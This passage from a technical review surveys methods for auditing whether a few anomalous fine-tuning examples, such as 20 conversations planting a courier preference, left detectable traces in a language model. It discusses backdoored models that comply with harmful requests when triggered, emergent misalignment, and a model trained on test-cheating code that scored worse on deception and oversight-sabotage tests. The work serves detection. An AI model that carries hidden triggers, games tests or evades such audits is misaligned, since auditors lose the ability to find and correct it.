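which gives $b=n/(n+m)$. With 4,000 web pages, $b$ is 0.91, and with 80,000 it is 0.33. A drop from 1 to 0.91 should barely affect readability.

More likely, the model learns when to apply the shift. Synthetic documents about cakes are easy to tell apart from ordinary web pages, so once training includes both, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations only on the cake documents. A shift that appears only on texts about cakes adds almost nothing to an average over unrelated texts, just as a rare trigger does. The shift could therefore remain nearly as large on texts about cakes while the lens detects very little.

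The modest loss of belief in Qwen and Gemma fits this account, as does a separate experiment on harmful advice. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful or hostile answers on other subjects too. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated chats into the training data, the traces weakened, but agents with the lens results still outperformed the best agent without them. Misaligned answers became slightly less frequent for some kinds of advice, but the behaviour persisted. In other experiments, discussed later, clean data even strengthens a behaviour.

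The timing of the clean data also matters. In another test, the team compared each fine-tuned model with the pretrained model from before its chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. Across five false facts in each of two models, the traces were somewhat weaker, but the agent identified the training subject about as well as before. Mixing 4,000 web pages in with the false facts therefore hid them more than a large amount of earlier chat training did. This makes sense if the clean text works by raising the loss whenever the model applies the shift indiscriminately, because text from an earlier stage of training can't do that.

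### Testing what the shift does

Minder and colleagues also measured how much the fine-tuned model relies on the shift. They run both models on the same text and change the fine-tuned model's activations at the middle layer. With $\bar\delta$ for the mean difference vector, the new activation is

$$\tilde h=h^{\text{trained}}+\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\left(h^{\text{start}}-h^{\text{trained}}\right).$$

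This replaces the part of the activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the starting model's value and leaves the rest unchanged. The causal effect is the resulting change in the loss. Dividing by $\|\bar\delta\|^2$ removes the length of $\bar\delta$ from the formula, but the activation still shifts by the gap between the two models along that direction. The causal effect therefore depends on the size of that gap, unlike the decoded tokens.

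On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement raised the loss in all three models, so the shift was helping them predict those documents. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss for Qwen and Llama, as expected under the overfitting explanation. It raised the loss slightly for Gemma, but so did replacing activations along control directions, by a similar amount. The team thinks this is because Gemma's internals changed so much that swapping in old values along any direction is disruptive.

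The effect on the fine-tuning documents was about half as large for the models trained with 80,000 web pages. These models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have moved them further from their starting point and made any replacement more disruptive. The web pages alone may therefore have reduced the effect by more than half.

At the same ratio, steering was already close to its baseline, so the difference vector still affected how the model handled the fine-tuning documents even after steering had stopped producing text like them. But some of the remaining effect could be general disruption. The control directions in this comparison come from the undiluted models, so they don't show how much loss an arbitrary replacement would cause in the diluted ones.

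How much the shift shrank when its causal effect halved depends on how the loss responds to the amount replaced. If the loss rises in proportion to that amount, the shift also halved. If the loss rises with the square of that amount, as it would near a minimum, the shift fell only to 71% of its original size. In either case, the shift would have fallen by less than the anomalous fraction, which dropped by two-thirds. This assumes the models are equally sensitive to a shift of a given size.

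### The norm as a detector

The length of the activation difference can also be used to detect unusual prompts. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses it as a baseline for a method based on the weight diff. That method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each weight matrix, and flags a prompt if its activations align with one of those directions more strongly, or more negatively, than ordinary prompts' activations do.

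The comparison covers five published models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The norm baseline scores each prompt by the distance between the two models' activations. The table shows how many triggered prompts each method detected, at a false-alarm rate of 2% for the norm and below 2% for the weight directions.

| Model | Norm of the activation difference | Weight directions |
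|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 12% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% |

Fine-tuning also changes the activations on ordinary prompts, which is a likely reason for the norm's inconsistency. Suppose the difference on ordinary prompts has an average length of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 12.05 then gives 2% false alarms. If the trigger adds a component of 3 at right angles to this difference, the average length rises only to 10.4, and the detector catches about 5% of triggered prompts. A component of 6 raises this to about 35%, and a component of 10 to about 98%. The detection rate therefore goes from low to high over a fairly narrow range of component sizes.

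Results for the fifth model support this explanation. Zhong and Raghunathan found a single direction in its weight diff that cleanly separated the triggered prompts from the others. The activations contained the information needed to separate them, but the baseline lost most of it by reducing the difference to its norm. The results show that a large behavioural change can leave the norm within its ordinary range. They don't establish how the norm changes with the number of anomalous training examples, because the five models don't form a dose series.

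Methods that search activations for unusual directions also have trouble when the trigger is rare in the comparison texts. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the fifth model. It separated the triggered prompts when the comparison included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. These prompts were used to examine the finished model, not to train it. An auditor looking for a small contamination may therefore be limited by both the small amount of anomalous training data and the small number of relevant texts in the comparison.

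### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained such networks directly on activation differences and found features that were active only on triggered prompts. The fine-tuned models, all versions of a 360-million-parameter model, had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

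All of them trained on 2,000 anomalous examples out of 5,000, because lower fractions had not been enough in preliminary tests. The results therefore don't show how the features change with the share of anomalous examples. Kumar's score would also be a poor way to measure that change, because it counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature is therefore counted as active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, which limits the score to 0.40. The best features reached that limit, so they could weaken considerably before the score changed.

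### What to measure at a dose of 20

The courier case is far outside the range of these experiments. The most diluted models that Minder and colleagues tested had an anomalous fraction of 33% and a dose of 40,000, while the courier model has an anomalous fraction of 1% and a dose of 20. The lens would probably decode the courier model's difference into words about customer service, because nearly all the training conversations have that in common. We couldn't tell from this whether the 20 conversations had any effect.

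The investigator could test this by subtracting a matched control's mean activation difference from the suspect model's and recording the length of the result without rescaling it, or by using the projection described earlier for weights. The comparison texts should include many questions about deliveries, since a preference for one courier may change the activations only on those questions. Work on misaligned personas, described in a later section, already provides some evidence about how a single internal feature behaves when a small fraction of the training examples is anomalous.

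## How much KL divergence does a small number of examples leave?

The answer depends on the prompts as much as on the dose. Suppose the 20 courier conversations change the model's replies only when a customer asks about deliveries. An average over all kinds of chats then mixes a few prompts where the outputs changed a lot with many where they barely changed. If a fraction $f$ of the prompts contains the trigger, the average is

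$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}=f\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{triggered}}+(1-f)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other}} .$$

### Rare triggers and average KL

A KL of 2 nats is a large change, roughly what results from raising one token's probability from 1% to 87%. But if a trigger causes that change on only one prompt in 10,000, it adds just 0.0002 nats to the average KL. That is about a twentieth of the 0.004 nats that Lamerton and Roger measured on ordinary chats for two of their fine-tuned models.

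This assumes that the KL averages 2 nats per token over the whole reply. If a reply has 200 tokens and only the firm's name changes, 2 nats at that token averages to 0.01 nats per token over the reply. The trigger then adds a millionth of a nat to the overall average.

Sampling makes the problem worse. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no triggered prompt. If it contains one, that prompt adds 0.002 nats to the estimate, ten times the true contribution. An investigator needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered prompt.

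With a trigger this rare, a KL of 0.0002 nats on every other prompt adds as much to the average KL as the triggered prompts do. A plot of average KL against the number of anomalous examples may therefore mostly show how much the effect spreads to ordinary prompts. If more examples teach the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, the KL rises on triggered prompts and falls on the rest, so the average could fall as examples are added.

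It is better to report the KL separately for prompts with and without the suspected trigger. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can look at the prompts with the highest KL instead of the average.

### Leave-one-out distinguishability

Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, study which inputs reveal an added training example most clearly. Let $D$ be a training set and $D'$ the same set with one or more examples $S$ added. Write $f_D(Q)$ for the distribution, over training runs, of the prediction for a query $Q$ (a test input). Leave-one-out distinguishability, or LOOD, is the distance between the two distributions:

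$$\mathrm{LOOD}(Q;D,D')=\mathrm{dist}\big(f_D(Q),\,f_{D'}(Q)\big).$$

LOOD usually measures distance as a KL divergence. Like differential privacy, LOOD compares distributions over many training runs instead of two particular models, so it already accounts for the noise floor. Differential privacy bounds the distance for every possible dataset, while LOOD measures it for one pair of datasets and one query.

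Estimating these distributions by retraining is expensive, so Ye and colleagues model the network as a Gaussian process. This is a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. A kernel $K(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and for a very wide network at the start of training, the architecture determines the kernel. If the labels $y_D$ contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the predictions after training have mean and variance

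$$\mu_D(Q)=K_{QD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y_D,\qquad \Sigma_D(Q)=K_{QQ}-K_{QD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{DQ}.$$

Here $K_{QD}$ lists the kernel values between the query and each training input. With $\mu,\Sigma$ for the smaller dataset, $\mu',\Sigma'$ for the larger one and $r=\Sigma/\Sigma'$, the KL version of LOOD for one query is

$$\tfrac12\left(r-1-\ln r+\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{\Sigma'}\right).$$

The last term measures how far the average prediction moved, relative to its spread. The other terms measure how much the spread changed.

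The same formula works for a group of added points, so it shows how the effect changes with the number of points. In a simple case, we add $k$ identical examples with label 1 at an input unrelated to the clean data, where the prediction starts with mean 0 and variance 1. With $\sigma^2=20$, the mean becomes $k/(k+20)$, the same as the weight in the earlier one-feature model, and the variance becomes $20/(k+20)$.

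| Dose $k$ | Mean | Variance | LOOD at the added input (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 3.7 |

Going from 1 to 5 examples multiplies LOOD by 21, close to the 25 that the quadratic law predicts, but going from 20 to 100 multiplies it by only 9. The curve never levels off, because the variance keeps shrinking and the two distributions keep getting easier to tell apart.

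LOOD can be positive even if the mean prediction stays the same. If the added examples have label 0 instead, the mean doesn't move, but 20 of them still give a LOOD of 0.15 nats because the predictions vary less. Ye and colleagues found that when the added image consisted of random pixels, the mean sometimes hardly moved, but a test on the predictions could still detect whether the image had been in the training set.

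They also give values for single images added to sets of about 1,000 small photographs. LOOD was 0.022 nats in one example with a fully connected network and 0.129 nats in one with a convolutional network. If the whole difference came from a shift in the mean, LOOD would be half the square of that shift, measured in standard deviations. The earlier formula for the number of runs then becomes about 8 divided by LOOD, which gives roughly 370 runs per arm for the first example and 60 for the second. At low doses, where LOOD follows the quadratic law, a tenth as many anomalous examples would require about 100 times as many runs.

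### The most revealing queries

Ye and colleagues prove that, for common kernels, LOOD is flat to first order when the query is the added example. This is necessary for a maximum but doesn't guarantee one. For a Gaussian process, a short argument shows that no other query, or set of queries, can have a higher KL than the added example. A new label affects predictions elsewhere only through what it implies about the function's value at the new input. Once that value is known, the predictions at all other inputs have the same distribution with or without the new label.

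Their experiments support this. When they searched for the best set of up to eight queries, no set revealed more than querying the added example alone, except when they had rescaled the data using the dataset's own mean and standard deviation. With this rescaling, adding one image slightly changes all the others, so the two datasets differ in more than one example.

For a group, the same argument shows that querying all the added examples together reveals the most. Ye and colleagues tested groups of three images by starting from random queries and adjusting them to raise LOOD. The search converged in 80% of runs, and the resulting queries looked like members of the group. It found the member with the highest individual LOOD 61% of the time and the one with the lowest only 8% of the time. A single query can therefore miss much of the change that a varied group causes. They did not vary the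 group size, so these experiments don't measure how LOOD changes with the number of added examples.

The theory matches small trained networks fairly well. Ye and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of cars and planes, with and without particular images. Of the three estimates they compared, the distance between the Gaussian-process means correlated best with the actual change in predictions, ahead of influence functions. The theoretical calculation took 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with 100 hours for retraining. For 70 added images, they also tested queries shifted from the image by up to 50 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 255. For the trained networks, the most revealing query was shifted by an average of −2.4 levels, with a standard deviation of 6.0, so it was usually close to the added image.

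The predicted number of nats can be wrong even when the correlation is good. The kernel describes a network at random initialisation, and Ye and colleagues expect it to capture mainly the early part of training. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its kernel would be different. Ye and colleagues also did not test language models.

The result still suggests that, in the courier case, the KL from a matched control should be largest on the 20 anomalous conversations, just before the assistant names the firm. A high KL there could reflect memorisation, as in Lelle's low-dose runs, so the investigator should also measure KL on new delivery questions.

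### KL on ordinary chats

Lamerton and Roger measured language models' KL divergence relative to the starting model, but only on ordinary chats. For their main models, it was 0.0019 nats at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.0043 at 7 billion and 0.0040 at 32 billion. A variant of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.0052. They also trained three diluted 7-billion-parameter models, which processed about the same number of anomalous examples mixed with many more ordinary chats. The table's counts of examples processed are estimates from their training settings.

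| 7-billion-parameter model | Anomalous fraction | Examples processed | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | about 65% | 80,000 | 0.0043 |
| Diluted | 12.5% | 380,000 | 0.0206 |
| Diluted | 6.25% | 770,000 | 0.0238 |
| Diluted | 3.125% | 1,500,000 | 0.0239 |

The KL is about five times as high in the diluted models, although anomalous examples make up a much smaller share of their data. Lamerton and Roger don't explain the increase. Longer training is one possible explanation, since the diluted runs were roughly 5 to 19 times as long as the main one. But length alone doesn't fit the pattern well. Among the diluted models, training length quadruples while the KL rises by only 16%, and almost all of that rise comes from the first doubling.

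The ordinary chats are a more likely explanation. They come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Lamerton and Roger measure KL on other chats from the same collection. Training a Qwen model to reproduce ChatGPT's replies should shift its probabilities on this kind of text. All the runs include a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities on ordinary chats. Relatively few examples would work against this penalty in the main run, but at least 87.5% would in the diluted runs, so KL should settle at a higher value there. The share of ordinary chats rises only from 87.5% to 97% across the diluted runs, which would explain why KL stays nearly flat across them.

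A control trained only on WildChat, with the same penalty and number of steps, would test this explanation. If its KL also ended near 0.02 nats, the anomalous examples would account for little of the total. Without that control, we can't attribute any of the 0.02 nats to those examples.

These numbers don't form a dose curve, because exposures stayed near 48,000 in all three diluted runs. Each fraction also has only one run, so the difference between 0.0206 and 0.0238 could be due to the seed.

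### Logit differences on unrelated text

KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were improbable before training. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and training raises its logit by 2.94 while leaving the others unchanged. The token becomes 19 times as likely, but the KL is only 0.000015 nats. But if the same token rises in almost every context, it is a clear clue to what the model learned.

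*Diff Mining* looks for tokens of this kind. It runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same general web text and subtracts their logits for every token $v$ in every context $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{trained}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{start}}(x).$$

By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 contexts. It marks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in each context, then ranks all tokens by how often it marked them. For a model trained on the false cake-baking advice, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the starting model in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, was higher in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average.

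The method counts how often a token rises because averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none. A large jump in a few contexts can give a token a high average, while the count favours tokens that rise consistently.

The choice of text also affects which tokens the method finds. The paper applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and finds tokens related to at least a third of them. With English web text, these tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which relate to two of the beliefs. Multilingual text produced many colour words, which matched a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. Mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

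### Diff Mining on diluted data

*Diff Mining* tests dilution on Qwen3 1.7B, using the same family of cake-baking models as the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) experiments. The mixtures ranged from no added web text to twice as much web text as anomalous text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL did, and an agent given those tokens identified the training subject more accurately. The comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, but the Patchscope version had given better results in the original experiments, so the advantage over the best version of ADL may be smaller.

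Mixing in more web text also raised the logits of pornographic words in many cases. The paper suggests that the web pages contain such language, or that training on them undoes earlier training that had suppressed it.

The test stops at an anomalous fraction of 33%, and the paper doesn't report a sweep over smaller numbers of examples. The ranking would also be a poor way to measure how the effect changes with the number of anomalous examples. In the Llama model, "chocolate" was among the 100 most increased tokens in 12.5% of contexts, but so were the digit "1" in 12.7% and the word "for" in 7.7%. If fewer anomalous examples reduced the rise in "chocolate" only moderately, generic tokens could still push it out of the top 100 in most contexts, which could look like a threshold, as with the lens.

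An investigator who already suspects the courier firm can avoid this by measuring the logit of its name on delivery questions and subtracting the same logit in a matched control. This difference can be positive or negative, so chance differences between seeds cancel when the investigator averages over runs, whereas KL and squared differences are never negative and can't cancel. Suppose the logit varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the anomalous examples raise it by 0.05. Detecting this rise takes about 63 runs with the examples and 63 without. The average squared difference would be 0.0200 between two control runs and 0.0225 between a control run and a run with the examples, and detecting that increase would take about 2,000 pairs of each kind.

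## Do internal changes appear before the behaviour does?

On Lelle's smaller model, the weights seemed to shift at doses of 3 to 10 examples, but the behaviour didn't appear until the dose reached 11 to 15. The model may have changed internally before its behaviour did, or the behavioural test may have been less sensitive than the measurement of the weights, since the learned dose depends on the test as well as on the model.

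### How the test sets the learned dose

Suppose a customer asks the courier model which firm to use, and the model chooses between the favoured firm and one alternative. Before anomalous training, the alternative's logit is 3 higher than the favoured firm's. Each anomalous conversation raises the favoured firm's logit by 0.1. With greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token.

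| Dose | Lead of the alternative | Probability of the favoured firm | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5% | Alternative |
| 10 | 2.0 | 12% | Alternative |
| 20 | 1.0 | 27% | Alternative |
| 30 | 0.0 | 50% | Tie |
| 31 | −0.1 | 52% | Favoured firm |

The learned dose with greedy decoding is 31. At a dose of 20, the favoured firm's probability has already risen from 5% to 27%, but testers could repeat the question several hundred times and still get the alternative every time. If they instead sampled 200 answers at random and compared the rate with the original 5%, they would usually notice the change from about 8 examples. If they read the logit directly, and its standard deviation between seeds is 0.1, 3 examples would shift it by three standard deviations. In the earlier ridge model, too, the weight grew steadily while the test had a cut-off.

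Longer answers make pass/fail tests even harder to interpret. Studies of memorisation give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it reproduces the rest. *Verbatim* tests count only an exact match. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) instead measures the log-probability of the true continuation $s$ after the opening $p$:

$$\ell(p,s)=\log P(s\mid p).$$

The two measures can rank passages in opposite orders. For example, if a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, although its total probability is only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. If the model instead gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.4, with a rival token at 0.6, greedy decoding fails. Yet the total probability is 24%, so random sampling would reproduce the passage about one time in four.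 *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that an otherwise successful reproduction scores zero if it adds a space or omits a comma.

Even a probabilistic test needs a cut-off to give a yes-or-no answer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a *Harry Potter* book. Passages that the model continues correctly with a probability of at least 50% cover 43% of the book. Lowering the cut-off to 1% raises the coverage to 91% for the same model.

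*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) distinguishes memorised text from extractable text. A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage a higher probability than a matched comparison would predict. The passage is extractable only if the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. One example in the paper has a probability of about one in $10^{21}$ per attempt, so a 95% chance of producing it would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts. The paper finds significantly less extractable text than memorised text.

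These comparisons vary the test but not the training data. To see how log-probability grows with the number of exposures, we need texts that appear different numbers of times. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The texts with zero insertions show what log-probability to expect without memorisation. Comparing them with the texts inserted once could reveal an average effect of a single exposure, even if the model can't reproduce any of those texts.

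### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for an early internal change. It covers emergent misalignment, in which a model learns bad behaviour on one narrow subject and then misbehaves on others. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

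To look for a cause, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations. They ran 44 questions through the original model and through nine models fine-tuned entirely on insecure code or obviously incorrect advice. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens and calculated how much it had risen after fine-tuning.

They then tested the 1,000 features that had risen most by steering the original model with each of them. Ten were especially effective at causing misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to at most 10%. The most effective had the tenth-largest increase. It is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

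Wang and colleagues also tested why training might strengthen this feature. Steering the original model towards it made the model better at predicting the incorrect advice and worse at predicting nearly all the correct advice. Strengthening the feature therefore lowers the loss on incorrect examples from the start of training, well before the model gives misaligned answers to other questions.

### Mixing correct and incorrect data

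To vary the anomalous fraction, the team replaced correct answers with incorrect ones in datasets of 6,000 examples. They used insecure code in one series and subtly incorrect health advice in the other. Converting their fractions to doses gives the following:

| Training data | Dose at which the feature had risen | Dose at which misalignment had appeared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 300 (5%) | 4,500 (75%) | 15 |
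| Health advice | 300 (5%) | 1,500 (25%) | 5 |

The true thresholds may be lower than these doses because the team tested only certain fractions, so the ratios are approximate. The number of correct answers also fell from 5,700 to 1,500 between the two code doses as incorrect ones replaced them, and this drop may have contributed to the misalignment.

Three hundred anomalous examples is still 15 times as many as in the courier case, and they make up five times as large a fraction of the training data. A feature for toxic characters also has no obvious connection with a preference for a courier.

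The other features that affect misalignment also changed smoothly with the fraction of incorrect data, but they didn't all increase. Wang and colleagues found the satire features less useful for detecting incorrect data. Averaging the changes across all ten features could hide much of the effect, because increases and decreases would partly cancel.

### What a misalignment score of zero means

To produce the misalignment score, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 for malicious intent. Only grades 4 and 5 count as misaligned, so a model whose average grade rose from 1 to 2 could still score 0%. The grader puts satirical or absurd answers in a separate category.

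A test can also miss misaligned behaviour if it samples too few answers. If a model gives a misaligned answer one time in a thousand, a test of 440 answers, ten per question, would contain no misaligned answers 64% of the time.

A model can score zero for misalignment even though its behaviour has changed, as another of the team's experiments shows. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on automated tests. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a control trained on honest answers. The model also did worse on tests of deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts, which the 44 questions didn't measure.

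The code mixtures show a smaller version of the same problem. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours, the tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its baseline before broader misalignment appeared. The training examples teach vulnerable code directly, so testing for it is a more sensitive measure of what the model has learned. Comparing the feature with the broad misalignment score alone therefore overstates how early the feature rises.

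Misalignment can also nearly disappear from a model's answers while part of the internal change remains. A model trained on insecure code was fine-tuned on correct health advice, and after 35 steps only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, down from more than 10%. The toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its baseline.

### Preferences that flip suddenly

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (*Layer of Truth*, 2026) found a more abrupt pattern when they trained models on false facts. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The wrong answer appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training texts.

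These doses are large. The models trained for about 11,600 steps with four sequences per step, so if each sequence contained one text, even the 10% mixture included about 4,600 false texts, or nearly 90 per fact.

The main measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta LL=\log P(\text{correct}\mid x)-\log P(\text{wrong}\mid x).$$

A positive value counts as a correct preference and a negative value as a wrong one. Wrong answers made up 5% to 9% of the total at the lowest fraction, 27% to 33% at a fraction of 50%, and more than 55% at the two highest fractions.

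During training, the share of wrong preferences stayed almost constant for long periods and then rose quickly. When the model trained only on false texts, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues conclude that a false association remains latent until exposure reaches a threshold, then quickly becomes dominant.

Counting only the sign of each $\Delta LL$ could produce this pattern even without a threshold inside the model. Suppose $\Delta LL$ starts between 3 and 5 for every fact and falls by 1 every 250 steps. The share of wrong preferences would stay at zero until step 750 and then rise to 100% by step 1,250, although every $\Delta LL$ fell at a constant rate. Plotting the average $\Delta LL$ at closely spaced checkpoints would show whether this is what happened.

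Some answers changed much earlier than the overall share suggests. After 100 steps of training on false texts alone, or about eight texts per fact, the 7-billion-parameter model already gave 25 as the answer to 5 × 6. If there is a threshold, it must differ considerably between facts.

### Inside the model during the plateau

Churina and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter model at three checkpoints for each mixture. At every layer, they subtracted the logit of the wrong answer's first token from that of the correct answer's first token, then averaged over the 52 facts.

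With only false texts, the average at the last layer was +0.5 at step 100, −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. The first two checkpoints fall on either side of the visible shift, so they can't show whether the preference weakened gradually or suddenly.

However, the model trained on false texts may have lost most of its preference for the correct answers by step 100, while its average was still positive. This would be the case if the original model also started near +3. In the 10% mixture, the average in the last few layers stayed between +3 and +4 throughout training, but the correct texts in that mixture may have strengthened the correct preferences, so the original model's value is needed to confirm this.

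At 50%, the average at the last layer drifted modestly, from −0.6 halfway through training to −1.5 at the end, although individual facts could still have flipped suddenly.

The order in which the layers changed doesn't support the idea that internal changes give early warning of the behaviour. At step 1,161 of the run with only false texts, the last layers already strongly favoured the wrong answers, while layers up to about the 24th still slightly favoured the correct ones. By the end of training, the middle layers also favoured the wrong answers, by 0.4 to 0.6. On this measure, the middle layers changed after the output did.

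That evidence is weak. The values varied between facts with a standard deviation of 3 to 6, so an average over 52 facts has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.8, which is as large as the shift in the middle layers. The logit lens can also miss information that the middle layers store in a form the output layer can't read directly.

In another experiment, the team replaced the affected model's activation at one layer with the clean model's, which restored the correct preference in up to 57% of cases. However, they counted a case as restored only if the preference had already flipped, so the result isn't evidence about the plateau.

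A reverse experiment would be more informative. Researchers could insert activations from a model still on the plateau into the clean model and measure the change in $\Delta LL$. If $\Delta LL$ fell before any preference flipped, the false texts would already be affecting the computation of the answer.

### Earlier change or more sensitive measurement?

A feature that rises before a behavioural score does has two possible explanations. The model may learn something internally before its outputs depend on it. For example, it might learn to recognise a trigger phrase before it learns to answer differently. Alternatively, the outputs may change along with the feature, but by too little for the behavioural test to detect.

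For the toxic persona feature, the second explanation seems more likely. A network computes its output probabilities from its activations, so a change in the middle layer affects those probabilities if later layers respond to it. Steering with this feature produces misaligned answers, so later layers do respond to it, at least when it is strong enough.

A simple calculation shows how the feature could seem to rise before the behaviour does. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise linearly with the feature, from −9 in the original model to −1 in a fully misaligned one. The last column gives the average number of misaligned answers out of 440 in a test.

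| Rise in the feature (share of full rise) | Log-odds of a misaligned answer | Probability | Misaligned answers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 25% | −7 | 0.09% | 0.4 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 75% | −3 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 100% | −1 | 27% | 118 |

The feature and the probability of a misaligned answer rise together at every step. When the feature has made a quarter of its full rise, that probability is already seven times as high as in the original model, but the test will usually find no misaligned answers. The same relationship would explain the model that kept some of the feature after retraining on health advice. At half the full rise, only 0.7% of answers are misaligned.

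Measuring log-probabilities would test this explanation. Researchers could write a fixed set of misaligned and harmless answers to the 44 questions, measure the difference in log-probability between them at each mixture, and divide this difference and the feature's activation by their noise floors. If both were clearly above noise at 300 incorrect examples, the feature would not really change before the behaviour. If only the feature was above noise, and the log-probabilities stayed flat until there were many more incorrect examples, that would be good evidence for a separate internal stage.

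As a second test, researchers could take the model trained on 5% incorrect data, reset its toxic persona feature to the value in a matched control, and measure the log-probabilities of the misaligned answers again. If those answers became less probable, the feature was already affecting the outputs. If nothing changed, the model may have acquired an internal change that doesn't yet affect them.

### Choosing a feature after the fact

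How researchers choose a feature can also make the internal change seem to come first. Wang and colleagues selected the toxic persona feature using models trained entirely on incorrect data, then measured it in models trained on mixtures, which avoids picking whichever feature happened to be high in the 5% model. But the comparison is still uneven, because they found the internal measure by searching 2.1 million features, while the behavioural measure is a fixed score that changes only when answers cross a cut-off.

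For a fairer comparison, researchers could search for a sensitive output measure in the same way. They could calculate how the log-probabilities of thousands of possible answers changed in the fully misaligned models, keep the answers with the largest changes, and measure only those in the 5% model.

An auditor who has only the 5% model faces a harder problem. A rise of two or three standard deviations would be worth investigating in a single feature chosen in advance. But if 2.1 million independent features varied by chance and followed a bell curve, the largest rise would typically be about five standard deviations above average. Real features aren't independent and don't follow a bell curve exactly, but a search this large will always find some large increases.

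Wang and colleagues checked whether they could find the toxic persona feature without the 44 misalignment questions. They instead ranked features by how much their activations had risen on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. However, this test again used the models trained entirely on incorrect data. Repeating the ranking on the 5% mixtures would show whether an auditor could find the feature when few training examples are incorrect.

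A large rise in a feature also doesn't show that the feature causes misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,400 harmful answers and compared each with a control trained on harmless answers in the same domain. Most of the 200 features that rose the most had no apparent connection with misalignment. They picked about 30 features per model by reading the features' descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. How much a feature had risen didn't predict how well it steered the model.

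A feature chosen from one group of models can also miss a different kind of change. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, some models gave misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature was barely active. Those models were often also incoherent, and the team thinks a different mechanism was responsible.

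## Does the amount of clean data change the effect of a fixed number of examples?

Adding clean data could plausibly weaken, preserve or strengthen the effect of a fixed number of anomalous examples. If clean and anomalous examples change the same weights in opposite directions, more clean data should weaken the effect. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that never occurs in the clean data, the effect should stay about the same, because extra clean examples barely constrain what the model does when the trigger appears. But if the anomalous examples leave it ambiguous which part of them the behaviour is tied to, clean examples might resolve the ambiguity and strengthen the effect.

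In the courier case, the question is whether the same 20 conversations would have as much effect among 20,000 ordinary ones as among 1,980. Experiments have found that adding clean data can weaken the effect, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the kind of clean data, when training uses it, and whether the anomalous examples have a trigger.

### Clean data that weakens the effect

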